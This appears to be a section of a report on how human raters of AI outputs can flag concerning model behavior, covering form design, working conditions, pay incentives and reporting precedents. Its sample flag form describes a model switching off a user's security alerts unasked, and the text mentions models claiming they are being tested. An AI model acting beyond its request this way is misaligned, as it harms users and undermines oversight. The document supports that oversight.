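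The closest feature to a concern flag in these tools is "Raise Issue", described in RedBrick AI's *comments and raised issues*. It lets a rater send a task to the project's administrators with a question. But the rater has to click "Skip" to find it, and raising an issue removes the task from the rater's queue until an administrator resolves the issue and returns it. This suits a broken task that nobody can score. A rater who wants to report the remark under the condolence letter can still score the task, and should not have to give it up to make the report.

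### Keeping the flag separate from the answer

A platform can let raters flag an item and still answer it. Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this for *URDUMMLU*, a multiple-choice test of how well language models know Urdu. Many of the questions came from school exams without an answer key, so the researchers hired 17 people to supply the answers and gave each question to two of them. Annotators could choose an answer, mark the question as unsure, correct a typing error or flag the question. They could flag it whether or not they had chosen an answer.

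The flag had five categories: several correct answers, no correct answer, an ambiguous question, a missing picture, and content that did not belong in the test. Annotators also wrote a short note. In one example, a scanning error had removed the superscripts from a physics question and made every option wrong. The annotator marked the question as unsure and flagged it with an explanation. The researchers told annotators to correct the text if that solved the problem, and to flag the question if someone else had to decide.

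At least one annotator flagged 1,247 of the 17,565 questions, or about 7%. The target pace was only 15 to 30 seconds per question, so people evidently use flags even when working quickly. But these annotators had advantages that raters of AI outputs would lack. Faulty questions were common and usually fell into a category the annotators knew, and the researchers had demonstrated each type of flag on real questions in a live training session. Unexpected model behavior is rarer and harder to recognize, so raters would probably flag a much smaller share of what they see.

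Tabassum and colleagues removed every question that either annotator had flagged, which makes sense for a test that needs reliable answers. A developer should not do the same with flagged responses in an evaluation, because that would remove some of the model's worst behavior and make the model look better than it is. The platform should therefore record the score and the flag separately, so that neither cancels the other.

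When raters record both a score and a flag, the developer can also use the two together to find gaps in the rubric. If a rater flags a response they scored 5 out of 5, the rubric probably leaves something out, whereas if they scored it low, the score may already reflect part of the problem.

### Questions and discussions after the task

A rater might dismiss a strange remark in the morning, then reconsider after seeing a similar one in the afternoon. An end-of-session question such as "Did the model do anything today that worried you, even slightly?" gives the rater another chance to report it. The question works better with a list of the day's tasks, each with its own flag button, because few people will remember which of 60 responses contained the remark.

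The answer "no" is also informative because it shows that the rater has at least read the question. When a rater never uses the flag button, the developer can't tell whether the rater saw nothing to report or forgot about the button. But a report at the end of the day can come too late for a fast training run like the one in 2019, which finished while the researchers slept. The question should therefore supplement an immediate flag.

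A discussion channel lets raters compare what they have seen separately. If around 95 raters have each seen the same rare remark about being tested, one rater who asks "Has anyone else seen this?" could remind dozens of them. The channel also allows follow-up questions, which Wang and colleagues could not ask about the comments they received. Ouyang and colleagues answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, and contractors who filled in a survey said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were. But only 19 people responded, and the survey was about the job in general.

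Discussion has its own drawbacks. If an experienced rater replies "it always does that", others may stop reporting the behavior. Raters who have read about a strange remark may start looking for it, so later flags no longer count as independent sightings. People may also paste confidential or harmful material into the channel. A developer can reduce these problems by having raters file a private flag first and then discuss it by its reference number, without copying the output. Someone who can look up the flag needs to read the channel, or the discussion will only spread worry among the raters.

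For most projects, it makes sense to combine a one-click flag and optional note with a question at the end of each session. The click should save the flag immediately, even if the rater writes nothing. The end-of-session screen can then list the day's flags and prompt the rater to add missing notes. A discussion channel is worth adding if the developer has enough staff to reply to messages.

### An example form

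The form below applies this to the slow computer. Its button is labeled "Flag a concern about the model" and appears beside each response, so a rater comparing two responses doesn't have to say which one they mean. The rater fills in the first five rows, of which only the first is required, and the system fills in the rest.

| Field | Who fills it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Rater, with one click or a keyboard shortcut | Response B flagged |
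| Which part? (optional) | Rater, by highlighting the text | "I've also turned off your security alerts." |
| What did the model do? (optional) | Rater, in any language | "Says it switched off the security alerts. The user only asked why the laptop was slow." |
| What kind of behavior was it? (optional, choose any) | Rater, from a list: threatened or deceived someone; said someone was testing it; did something nobody asked for; another AI system misbehaved; something else (opens a text field); not sure | Did something nobody asked for |
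| Why does it worry you? (optional) | Rater | "The user might not notice." |
| Prompt | System | The whole conversation so far, with any instructions to the model that the rater could not see |
| Full output | System | Response B in full, with Response A for comparison |
| Checkpoint | System | A code that only the developer can match to a saved version of the model |
| Generation settings | System | The settings needed to try to reproduce the response |
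| Time | System | Generated at 09:41, flagged at 10:16 (UTC) |
| Scores | System | Accuracy 5 out of 5, tone 5 out of 5 |
| Versions | System | Rubric 4, form 2 |
| Amount read | System | Opened all of Response B |
| Rater | System | A code in place of the rater's name |
| Reference number | System, which also shows it to the rater | F-20831 |

The system has to attach the technical details because raters like Katya often cannot know them. The developer can send the vendor each task with a code for the checkpoint that only the developer can decode, so the vendor's platform can pass the code along without revealing anything about the model. The safety team can then use the code and the full prompt to try the same request on the same version. If it had only a comment such as "the computer one was creepy", it would first have to find the response.

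The separate options for distress, illegal content and private information should sit beside the flag button, outside this form, so that the form does not automatically copy the output when a rater chooses one.

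## Why raters leave the flag unused

A rater may notice an alarming response and still not click the flag button beside it. Researchers who study organizations use the term "employee silence" for cases where people know about a problem at work but don't tell anyone who could deal with it. Raters might stay silent because flagging takes unpaid time, because time limits and quality scores penalize slow or unusual work, or because they fear losing access to tasks. They might also be unsure what counts as alarming, expect nothing to happen, or assume someone else has already reported it.

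No published study appears to have measured how any of these causes affects the number of concern flags that AI raters file. Raters' working conditions are well documented, but their effect on flags has to be inferred. The most detailed figures come from the survey by AWU-CWA (the Communications Workers of America branch for Alphabet workers) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They piloted the questionnaire with union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

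This was not a random sample, and people with grievances had more reason to answer. The percentages show that certain conditions exist at several large vendors, but they do not reliably show how common they are across the industry.

### Unpaid minutes

Many raters are paid a fixed amount per task, or only for the time the vendor thinks a task should take. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to check a video that could be three hours long. If the check took ten minutes, the worker was still paid for five.

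Raters who are paid per task write notes for free. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.25. A rater who adds a one-minute note works six minutes for the same money, so the hourly rate for that task falls to $12.50. The unpaid minute is worth only 25 cents, but 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

Raters also do a lot of other unpaid work. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and its competitors. One British contractor had done about 36 hours of paid work in three months and 12 hours of unpaid training. Outlier replied to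 AlgorithmWatch's questions about wage theft but didn't answer the specific points. Outlier's general manager has said that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars on the platform in a year.

Unpaid time probably discourages raters from writing notes more than from clicking the flag, because a click takes only a second or two. If unpaid time is the main problem, a developer should see many flags with empty comment fields. Raters who are paid hourly for all their time should also write more notes than those paid a fixed amount per task.

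### Time limits and quality scores

When a task has a strict deadline, taking a minute to write a flag can cost the rater the pay for the whole task. On some Outlier projects, a task expires when its time runs out and the rater earns nothing for it. A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had found two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't work out how to fix the other, and faced losing all the pay for the task as time ran out.

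Suppose a one-hour task pays $15 and writing a note takes a minute. If a rater near the deadline thinks the note would add a 10% chance of missing it, the expected loss is $1.50, six times the 25 cents that the minute is worth. A rater with half an hour left would face almost no such risk. Strict deadlines should therefore discourage flags most on long or difficult tasks, including the agent transcripts in which unexpected behavior is already hard to spot.

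Softer time limits also create pressure. In the survey, 69% of respondents had jobs with an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of this group said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% said they escalated or skipped tasks at least once in a while because the time was too short, and 33% did so every week. This is the most direct evidence that working conditions change what developers learn from raters. However, these figures combine skipped tasks with escalated ones, which at least reach someone else.

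According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), a proposed class action makes a similar complaint, alleging that Scale AI gives workers too little time to develop safeguards, such as draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence. If the allegation is true, workers had too little time even when safety was the purpose of the task.

A fast pace does not always stop raters from flagging. The annotators in the Urdu test still flagged while working fast, though they had trained for it. Losing pay for running over time may discourage raters more than the pace itself.

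Quality scores add another pressure. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear which metrics they had to meet to remain in good standing. Raters who don't know how the vendor judges them can't tell whether a flag will count against them, so they have a reason to keep their records looking ordinary. One former Outlier worker, a business expert, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. Managers often advised the worker to raise their average by completing more good tasks rather than deal with an appeal. A rater who had been through this might well score a strange response and move on without flagging it.

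### Fear of losing work

Raters can lose their income suddenly and without explanation. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of that group received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months for supposedly violating community guidelines. Support sent what looked like an automated reply, and the worker returned only after a friendly manager intervened. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's MTurk platform, said that platforms explain little about suspensions because they want to keep scammers out. That is a legitimate concern, but the lack of explanation also leaves honest workers guessing what they did wrong.

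Even a small risk of suspension could outweigh the other costs of flagging. The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week, worth $435 at the median wage. If a rater thinks a flag has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a week's unpaid suspension, the expected loss is about 44 cents, more than the value of the minute spent writing the flag. The rater gets no direct benefit from a correct flag to offset this loss.

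Raters also learn from what happens to colleagues who speak up. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes the case of Ricardo Levario, who worked on Google's AI products through GlobalLogic. In January 2025, he and other union members used the company's internal social channels to send about 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and working conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned using these channels during working hours. At a meeting, a manager told staff not to "bring in negativity". Levario then filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company. The head of human resources replied at 8:59 am on a Monday, and Levario had lost his job by 1 pm that day.

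Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union took the case to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organize. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had fired Levario for starting conversations about wages, and that the firing made his colleagues less willing to exercise their rights. Google replied that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their working conditions. It added that it audits suppliers' compliance with its code of conduct. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment to Eidelson and declined to comment for Fraizer's article.

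GlobalLogic later fired a second rater, Michael Bailey, after he shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, told Fraizer about a "culture of fear" in which people learned they had been laid off when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning.

The disputes were about pay and organizing, and none of these people lost their jobs for reporting a model's behavior. A note about a strange chatbot response doesn't threaten an employer in the same way. But a warning against "negativity" is vague enough to cover such a note, and raters who have seen colleagues fired might not want to risk writing one.

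A lawsuit against Outlier's owner comes somewhat closer to concern flags because it involves complaints about the content of tasks. According to ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, six contractors sued Scale AI and related companies in January 2025 over psychological harm from disturbing material. They allege that workers who asked for psychological help were ignored and faced retaliation after voicing concerns about trauma. The article does not include the companies' response to these allegations, which concern the material's effect on workers rather than the behavior of a model.

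A worker in the survey who has complex post-traumatic stress disorder similarly said that the worst part of handling sensitive content was having to "stay silent and not complain" because the company could let them go at any moment. Someone afraid to ask for a break from disturbing material might also hesitate to report that the model produced some of it unexpectedly.

Confidentiality rules can also make raters afraid to use the flag. Outlier requires contractors to sign nondisclosure agreements, and one contractor told AlgorithmWatch that it was "strictly forbidden" to discuss who they suspected the clients were. A flag sent through the platform would not normally break such a rule, but a rater could reasonably worry that a note saying "this chatbot claims to be made by another company" would. Clear promises about confidentiality and pay could remove some of these risks if raters believed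 them.

### Doubt about what counts

Raters who are unsure how to do their ordinary work will probably be even less sure about behavior outside the rubric. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 46% of respondents said they were given tasks without adequate training several times a week or more, and another 37% said this happened at least once a month. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described having to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that did not cover the range of AI responses workers had to rate.

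Raters may also be unable to ask colleagues for help. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions while expecting 97% accuracy. If a model claims that someone is testing it, a rater in that position can't easily find out whether such claims are normal.

Instructions can also teach raters to work past their doubts. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters who lacked expertise in a specialized subject to pass the response to someone who knew more, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Although the change concerned specialist knowledge, raters could apply the same habit to a sentence they find inexplicable.

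Some cases are hard to classify even for an attentive rater. One worker in the survey saw a model claim that ginkgo, a herbal supplement, could control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. The worker knew this was false. The error belongs under accuracy if the rubric has that category, but someone might follow the advice and delay seeing a doctor. A rater told to flag "alarming" behavior but not ordinary mistakes could justify either flagging it or not.

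Doubt can keep people silent even when they have little to fear. In the experiment by Kates and colleagues, almost none of the physicians who noticed the misplaced sentence proposed telling the radiology department, although the exercise was on paper and nobody's job was at risk. This suggests that protecting raters from punishment won't produce many flags if raters dismiss unexpected behavior as a glitch.

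### Expecting nothing to happen

Raters have less reason to write a report if they think nobody will read it. The survey shows that many of them hear little back about other matters. A worker who had used several platforms said that vendors often rejected tasks without explaining why. Another, at the staffing firm Digitive, never got a clear answer about what data the company was collecting or how it used the metrics.

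Some raters want to say more about the models. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that people who rated AI responses were often frustrated because they could not give detailed feedback that might improve the tool. Many respondents also worried about AI's wider effects, and 74% were concerned about disinformation. This makes indifference a less convincing explanation for why raters leave the flag unused, although people who answer a union's survey may care more than most.

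Reporting a fault in an AI tool can also create more work for the person who reports it. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, said her team spent about a quarter of the day answering Google's complaints about quality errors. Google wanted the writers to prove that its own AI tool had introduced the errors, so they had to search through old versions of the text. Writing documents is different from rating responses, but a rater who expects to have to prove that a model misbehaved might not report it.

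Outlier also hides its clients behind project names such as "Cabbage Patch" and "Jellyfish Rubrics", according to AlgorithmWatch. Raters may not know who would receive a flag or whether that person could act on it. Because many projects are short, even a quick investigation might finish after the rater has left.

The lack of feedback is well documented, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes AI raters stop flagging. The problem is also not universal, since the contractors who helped train InstructGPT could ask OpenAI's researchers questions. If the lack of replies discourages raters, they should send a flag or two early in a project, then stop when nobody responds. If fear is the reason instead, some raters would never send a first flag, and a whole team might stop flagging after a colleague is suspended.

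### Leaving it to someone else

A rater may assume that other raters have already reported a problem, or that the developer knows about it. There appears to be no direct evidence that AI raters do this, but the volunteer's dilemma, a simple model from game theory, shows how it could happen.

Suppose that *n* raters see the same alarming response. Each values having someone report it at *v*, and flagging it costs the person who does so *c*, which is less than *v*. Flagging leaves a rater with *v* − *c* for certain. Keeping quiet brings *v*, but only if at least one of the others flags. If all the raters stay silent with the same probability *q*, and none can do better by changing their behavior, the two choices must be equally good:

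$$v-c = v(1-q^{n-1})$$

Solving for *q* gives the probability that one rater stays silent, and raising it to the power *n* gives the probability that they all do:

$$q = \left(\frac{c}{v}\right)^{1/(n-1)}, \qquad q^n = \left(\frac{c}{v}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the trouble of flagging a response is a tenth of the value of having it flagged, the chance that nobody flags it is 1% with two raters, about 3% with three and almost 8% with ten. Showing the response to more raters makes a report less likely because each has more reason to leave it to the others.

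Real raters don't make this calculation, and many don't know how many other people will see a response. The model also applies only to raters who care enough to flag if nobody else would. When flagging is more trouble than raters think a report is worth, nobody flags, however many people see the response. Making flagging easier is therefore likely to help more than reminding raters that others may be relying on them. Still, a developer should avoid telling raters that "thousands of people are reviewing this model", and should say that several reports of the same problem are welcome. Some responses reach only one rater, so nobody else can report them.

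### What a low flag count can mean

A low flag count may mean that the model rarely misbehaved or that raters rarely reported misbehavior. Suppose raters on each of two projects judge 10,000 responses and correctly flag five. The developer sees the same count from both, even if the model produced only five alarming responses on the first project but 100 on the second, where raters left the other 95 unreported.

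The number of flags depends on both how many alarming responses the model produces and what share of them raters flag, so the count alone doesn't reveal either. Comparing two checkpoints has the same problem if working conditions changed between them. If a vendor shortens its time limits just as a new checkpoint arrives, raters could flag less often, and the drop would look like an improvement in the model. To tell the difference, the developer needs to measure the share that raters flag separately, for example by placing alarming outputs among ordinary tasks and checking how many raters flag.

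Platform data can still suggest why raters don't use the flag. The signs in the table are predictions, and each could have another cause. For instance, raters near a deadline might flag less because they read less carefully, and a team might stop flagging after a firing because it also moved to a different model. The developer could test an explanation by making the suggested change for a randomly chosen group of raters and comparing their flags with everyone else's.

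| Cause | Evidence from AI raters | Sign in platform data | Change that would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging takes unpaid time | Raters report much unpaid work; the effect on flags is inferred | Many flags have no note, and raters on hourly pay write more notes than those paid per task | Pay for the time spent on a flag |
| Time limits and quality scores penalize slow or unusual work | Raters say short limits make them skip or escalate tasks; the effect on flags is inferred | Flags are rare on tasks finished close to the limit, and raters often skip long responses | Stop the timer while the form is open, and leave flags out of speed and quality scores |
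| Raters fear losing access to tasks | Raters report unpaid suspensions and allege retaliation in disputes over pay and trauma; the effect on flags is inferred | Flags drop across a team after a suspension or firing | Hide the rater's identity from the vendor's managers, and promise in writing not to penalize honest flags |
| Raters do not know what counts as alarming | Raters report poor training; the effect on flags is inferred | Raters often choose "not sure", and groups with different training flag similar responses at very different rates | Give examples and practice items, and name someone who can answer questions |
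| Raters expect nothing to happen | Raters report little feedback on their work; the effect on flags is inferred | Raters send one or two flags, receive no reply and stop | Acknowledge each flag and tell raters what came of it when possible |
| Raters assume someone else has reported it | No direct evidence; the cause itself is inferred | Each rater is less likely to flag a response when told that many others will see it | Say that repeat reports are useful, and hide other raters' flags until the rater has submitted |

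## Paying and protecting raters who flag

A rater who earns $20 an hour and spends three unpaid minutes on a concern flag loses $1. A developer can easily cover that dollar, but how it pays affects what raters report. It could pay for the time, pay a flat fee per flag, pay a bonus when a reviewer confirms the flag, or offer recognition without money. Payment does little for raters who fear losing work for flagging, so they also need protection.

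### Four ways to pay

No public figures show what share of concern flags reviewers confirm, so suppose it is 5%. If a bonus for confirmed flags is the only payment, an honest rater breaks even when the bonus *B*, in dollars, satisfies

$$0.05 \times B = 1, \qquad B = 20$$

The table compares what raters would earn from a careful flag that takes three minutes and an empty one that takes ten seconds.

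| Method | Average pay for a careful flag | Pay for an empty flag | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid time at $20 an hour | $1 | About 6 cents | Raters may leave the form open to run up time |
| Flat fee of $1 | $1 | $1, or $360 an hour | Empty flags pay 18 times as much as ordinary work |
| Bonus of $20 on confirmation | $1, but 19 flags out of 20 earn nothing | Nothing, unless a reviewer confirms it by luck | Honest raters carry the risk |
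| Recognition without money | Nothing | Nothing | Raters still lose the $1 |

If raters behaved the same way under every method, the first three would each cost the developer $1,000 for 1,000 careful flags. But the bonus makes a rater's pay depend on luck. A rater who files 20 careful flags gives up $20 of paid work and has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of receiving no bonus.

A bonus for confirmed flags also discourages raters from submitting flags they're unsure about, even though the developer should want those flags. If a rater thinks a strange remark has a 2% chance of being confirmed, flagging it earns 40 cents on average but takes $1 of the rater's time. Telling raters that they don't need to be sure does little to change this if their pay depends on being right.

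Careless flags can still be profitable. A flag that takes ten seconds uses about 5.6 cents of a rater's time, so a $20 bonus covers the cost of careless flagging if reviewers confirm just one flag in 360. Raters who write their own prompts could also get a model to make a threat and then claim the bonus for reporting it.

Paying for time avoids most of these problems because raters earn the same for flagging as for ordinary work. But when no tasks are available, a rater could file flags to get paid for time spent waiting. The developer can prevent this by accepting flags only on responses it has assigned to that rater. It could also cap automatic payment at five minutes per flag, or $1.67, and let raters request more when a long transcript takes longer.

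### Paying trainee doctors for safety reports

The closest evidence on paying for reports comes from US teaching hospitals, where trainee doctors have traditionally filed few reports about mistakes. *Improving Resident and Fellow Engagement in Patient Safety* (Turner, Bae et al., 2018) describes a bonus program at Duke University. In the year before it began, trainees submitted 74 of the institution's 16,498 safety reports. They submitted 1,288 in the first year, then 1,234 and 1,350 in the next two. The target was an average of two reports per trainee in each training program, and 516 trainees (57%) received the payment.

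This was a before-and-after comparison, and Duke introduced a training module at the same time and put a link to the reporting system on a homepage that trainees already used. The bonus may have caused much of the increase, but it's impossible to tell how much from these figures. They also cover only the number of reports, not how many were useful.

Oregon Health & Science University offered trainees a retirement benefit worth 1.5% of their salary and ran an educational campaign, and their reports rose 5.6-fold (Scott, Weimer and English, 2011). The program covered 680 trainees, and their reports of near misses increased from 6% to 27%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Financial Incentives and Education May Increase Adverse Outcomes Reporting Among Residents*. This is an encouraging sign of quality because a near miss can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't show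 whether the typical report became more or less useful.

Hospitals have also increased reporting without offering money. Tevis, Schmocker and Wetterneck (2020), in *Adverse event reporting*, gave trainees a safety orientation and simplified the reporting system, and reports at one hospital rose by 230%. This supports making the flag easy to use before adding a reward.

Even at Duke, trainees had reasons besides money to report. *Success of a Resident-Led Safety Council*, by Cohen, Pelletier and colleagues, describes an unpaid council of pediatric trainees that reviewed reports and fixed problems. In 2016–17, while the bonus program was running, pediatric trainees filed 3.8 reports each and other trainees filed 1.1. The council may not explain this gap, because the pediatric trainees already filed 3.0 reports each in 2014–15 and the increase was not statistically significant. But 27 of the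 30 who answered a 2017 survey believed that someone would address a concern they reported.

Some hospitals reward something other than the number of reports. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* describes paying trainees who proposed the best solution to a reported problem and giving trainees individual feedback on their reports. *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents* identifies recognition as one of several measures that can increase reporting. A developer could thank raters for especially clear notes, whether or not reviewers confirmed the concern. The thanks should be private, because public praise would reveal who had flagged.

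The Duke target would not suit raters. A hospital can ask every trainee for two reports a year because hospitals have plenty of mistakes and near misses to report. A quota for concern flags would push raters to invent problems when a model behaves well. Trainee doctors also have salaries, colleagues who know them and careers to protect, so they have more to lose from filing junk reports than an anonymous rater who earns a fee for each flag.

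### The end of curl's bug bounty

In April 2019, the project behind curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, started a bug bounty, which paid strangers for reporting security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), calls the bounty's early years a success. He counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which researchers received over $100,000.

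For years, the curl team confirmed more than 15% of the reports sent to its bug bounty as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in worthless reports written with AI and more poor reports with no obvious sign of AI. The average reward had been $1,220 in the bounty's first five and a half years. At that rate, even a report with a 1 in 100 chance of being confirmed is worth about $12 on average, which is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. But each report took time from three or four team members.

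Curl ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that bounties give people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems. The number of reports then fell substantially, though curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which may have discouraged some people from reporting. In March, curl returned to HackerOne without the bounty.

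Later events make it harder to blame the money alone. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly all the reports still involved AI. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports during 2025.

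The bounty probably attracted worthless reports when AI made reports easy to write but rarely got them right. Better AI tools then improved the reports, even though curl offered no reward. Raters can flag only the responses they receive, and their flags are usually quicker to check than reports to curl. But a rater could have a chatbot write a note with very little effort, so a flat fee or large bonus would also risk attracting worthless flags.

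### AI-written notes

Some raters already use chatbots for their ordinary work. Joseph Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, 2026) that vendors had removed multiple contractors working on OpenAI projects for doing so. One contractor said people lose their jobs for it "all the time". Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

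AI-written text is hard to recognize even when it is banned. According to an internal document, contractors who review other people's work are not supposed to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They instead look for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation and unusually fast work. They are also not supposed to explain their suspicions, since this would help people hide their use of AI.

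These rules could discourage honest flags. A rater who stops mid-task to write a polished note might worry about looking suspicious, and would have trouble answering an unexplained accusation. Reviewers are also barred from using AI translation, so a rater with weak English might expect trouble for using it in a note. The developer should exempt flags from these checks and judge them by whether the response contains what the rater describes, which requires only a rough note in the rater's own language.

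Another contractor told Joseph Cox that they sometimes chose the worst responses to sabotage training. Someone like that could also send false flags. Checking the original response would catch a made-up quotation, but reviewers would need the conversation attached to the flag to tell whether a rater had deliberately provoked the behavior.

### Why paying for agreement works poorly

A developer could try to avoid checking flags by paying raters when their answers match. Peer prediction, a more sophisticated version of this idea, uses one person's answer to predict other people's answers and pays that person according to how good the prediction is. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who designed it for cases where nobody can check the truth.

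Paying raters simply for agreeing fails badly when the behavior is rare or easy to miss. Suppose two raters see the same alarming response, and each has a 30% chance of noticing and flagging it. Each earns $1 if they both flag it or both stay silent. A rater who has noticed the problem can expect to earn 30 cents by flagging it and 70 cents by staying silent.

Paying more than $2.33 for a matching flag would make flagging the better choice in this example. But then two raters could earn even more by flagging every response. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes this as a longstanding weakness of peer prediction, in which participants can sometimes earn more if they all give uninformative answers than if they tell the truth.

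Some newer designs pay for agreement on the same task and subtract the agreement between answers to different tasks. Raters who always stay silent then earn nothing, because they agree equally often in both cases. This helps with common behaviors, but rare ones leave very little to earn. Let *p* be the share of responses that each rater flags and *m* the share that both flag. With $1 at stake per response, an honest rater's average payment in dollars is

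$$2(m-p^2)$$

If one response in 1,000 is alarming and each rater independently flags 30% of those, *p* is 0.0003 and *m* is 0.00009. The rater earns about 18 cents per 1,000 responses, which is too little to reward careful reading.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that people do not often use peer prediction in practice, and that participants in laboratory experiments do not always tell the truth under it. Flags rarely need peer prediction, because a reviewer can check most of them. It also can't score a flag when only one rater sees the response, because there is no other rater's report to compare it with.

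### Penalties for missed problems

A developer could also try to get more flags by punishing raters who fail to report something. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) explains how this can backfire, using the example of banks that must report suspicious transactions to the US government. A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report money laundering, but is not fined for reporting an innocent customer. In Takáts's model, investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the transaction was.

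If 5% of transactions involve money laundering and a bank judges each transaction correctly 90% of the time, one it judges suspicious has about a 32% chance of being money laundering, and one it judges normal has about a 0.6% chance. If the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, investigators know where to look. If it reports every transaction, each reported one has only a 5% chance of being money laundering, and the reports don't help investigators choose which to examine.

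The bank has a reason to report even a normal-looking transaction when

$$\beta_0 I_0 F > c$$

where *β₀* is the chance that the transaction is money laundering after all, *I₀* is the chance that investigators would discover this without a report, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of reporting. A moderate fine makes the bank monitor its customers and report suspicious cases. A very large one makes it report everything, and the number of successful prosecutions falls back to what it would be without any reports.

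The same calculation shows why penalties for missed problems and one-click flags are a bad combination. Suppose a harmless-looking response has a 0.58% chance of hiding a real problem, and the developer has a 10% chance of discovering that problem later. If a flag costs the rater $1 in time, flagging harmless-looking responses becomes worthwhile only when the penalty exceeds about $1,720. If the flag takes two seconds and costs about one cent, a penalty of about $19 is enough. The risk of losing an hour's work would therefore give raters a reason to flag nearly everything.

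Takáts found US data that fit the model. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines increased. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are national totals, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons.

Evidence from Italy suggests that oversight need not have this effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared inspected banks, before and after their inspections, with banks that were not inspected. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps up to a point and then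 does harm.

Takáts proposed lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. A fee would make little sense for raters, who already lose income when they flag. Stenberg also rejected a fee for curl, partly because it would keep out some people with real problems to report. A developer should instead avoid penalizing individual raters for missed problems. If it plants alarming responses to measure how many raters notice them, it should keep the results out of raters' quality scores and use them to improve the instructions.

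### No penalty for unconfirmed flags

Raters also need protection when they flag something that turns out to be harmless. If reviewers confirm 5% of flags, an honest rater who files three has an 86% chance of having none confirmed. A vendor that removed people after three unconfirmed flags would mostly remove honest raters.

HackerOne lowers a person's reputation score when a project rejects their report. Stenberg found this a weak deterrent because people could open new accounts. A similar penalty could deter raters far more, because losing an account may mean losing their income. The most cautious raters would probably stop flagging first.

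The developer should punish only deliberate abuse, such as inventing a quotation or filing hundreds of identical notes. If a rater sends many poor flags in good faith, the developer can limit the rater's paid time for flagging and offer more training. The developer, rather than the vendor, should decide what counts as abuse, since a vendor's manager may want to get rid of a rater for other reasons. It should also tell the rater what the evidence is and allow an appeal.

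### Hiding who flagged

US aviation has dealt with similar fears since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's license, so pilots have a strong reason not to tell it about their mistakes. The reports therefore go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA staff may call the reporter for details, but they remove names and other identifying information before adding a report to a public database. They send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

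Pilots also receive limited immunity. The FAA's rules forbid it from using these reports to punish people, unless a report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still put the violation on record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was accidental and did not reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must also have filed a report within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years.

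A rating platform could copy the separation between whoever receives a report and whoever has power over the reporter. The vendor would know each rater's name and code, while the developer would see only the code and the flag. Neither could link the name to the flag on its own, and the safety team could still send the rater questions through the platform.

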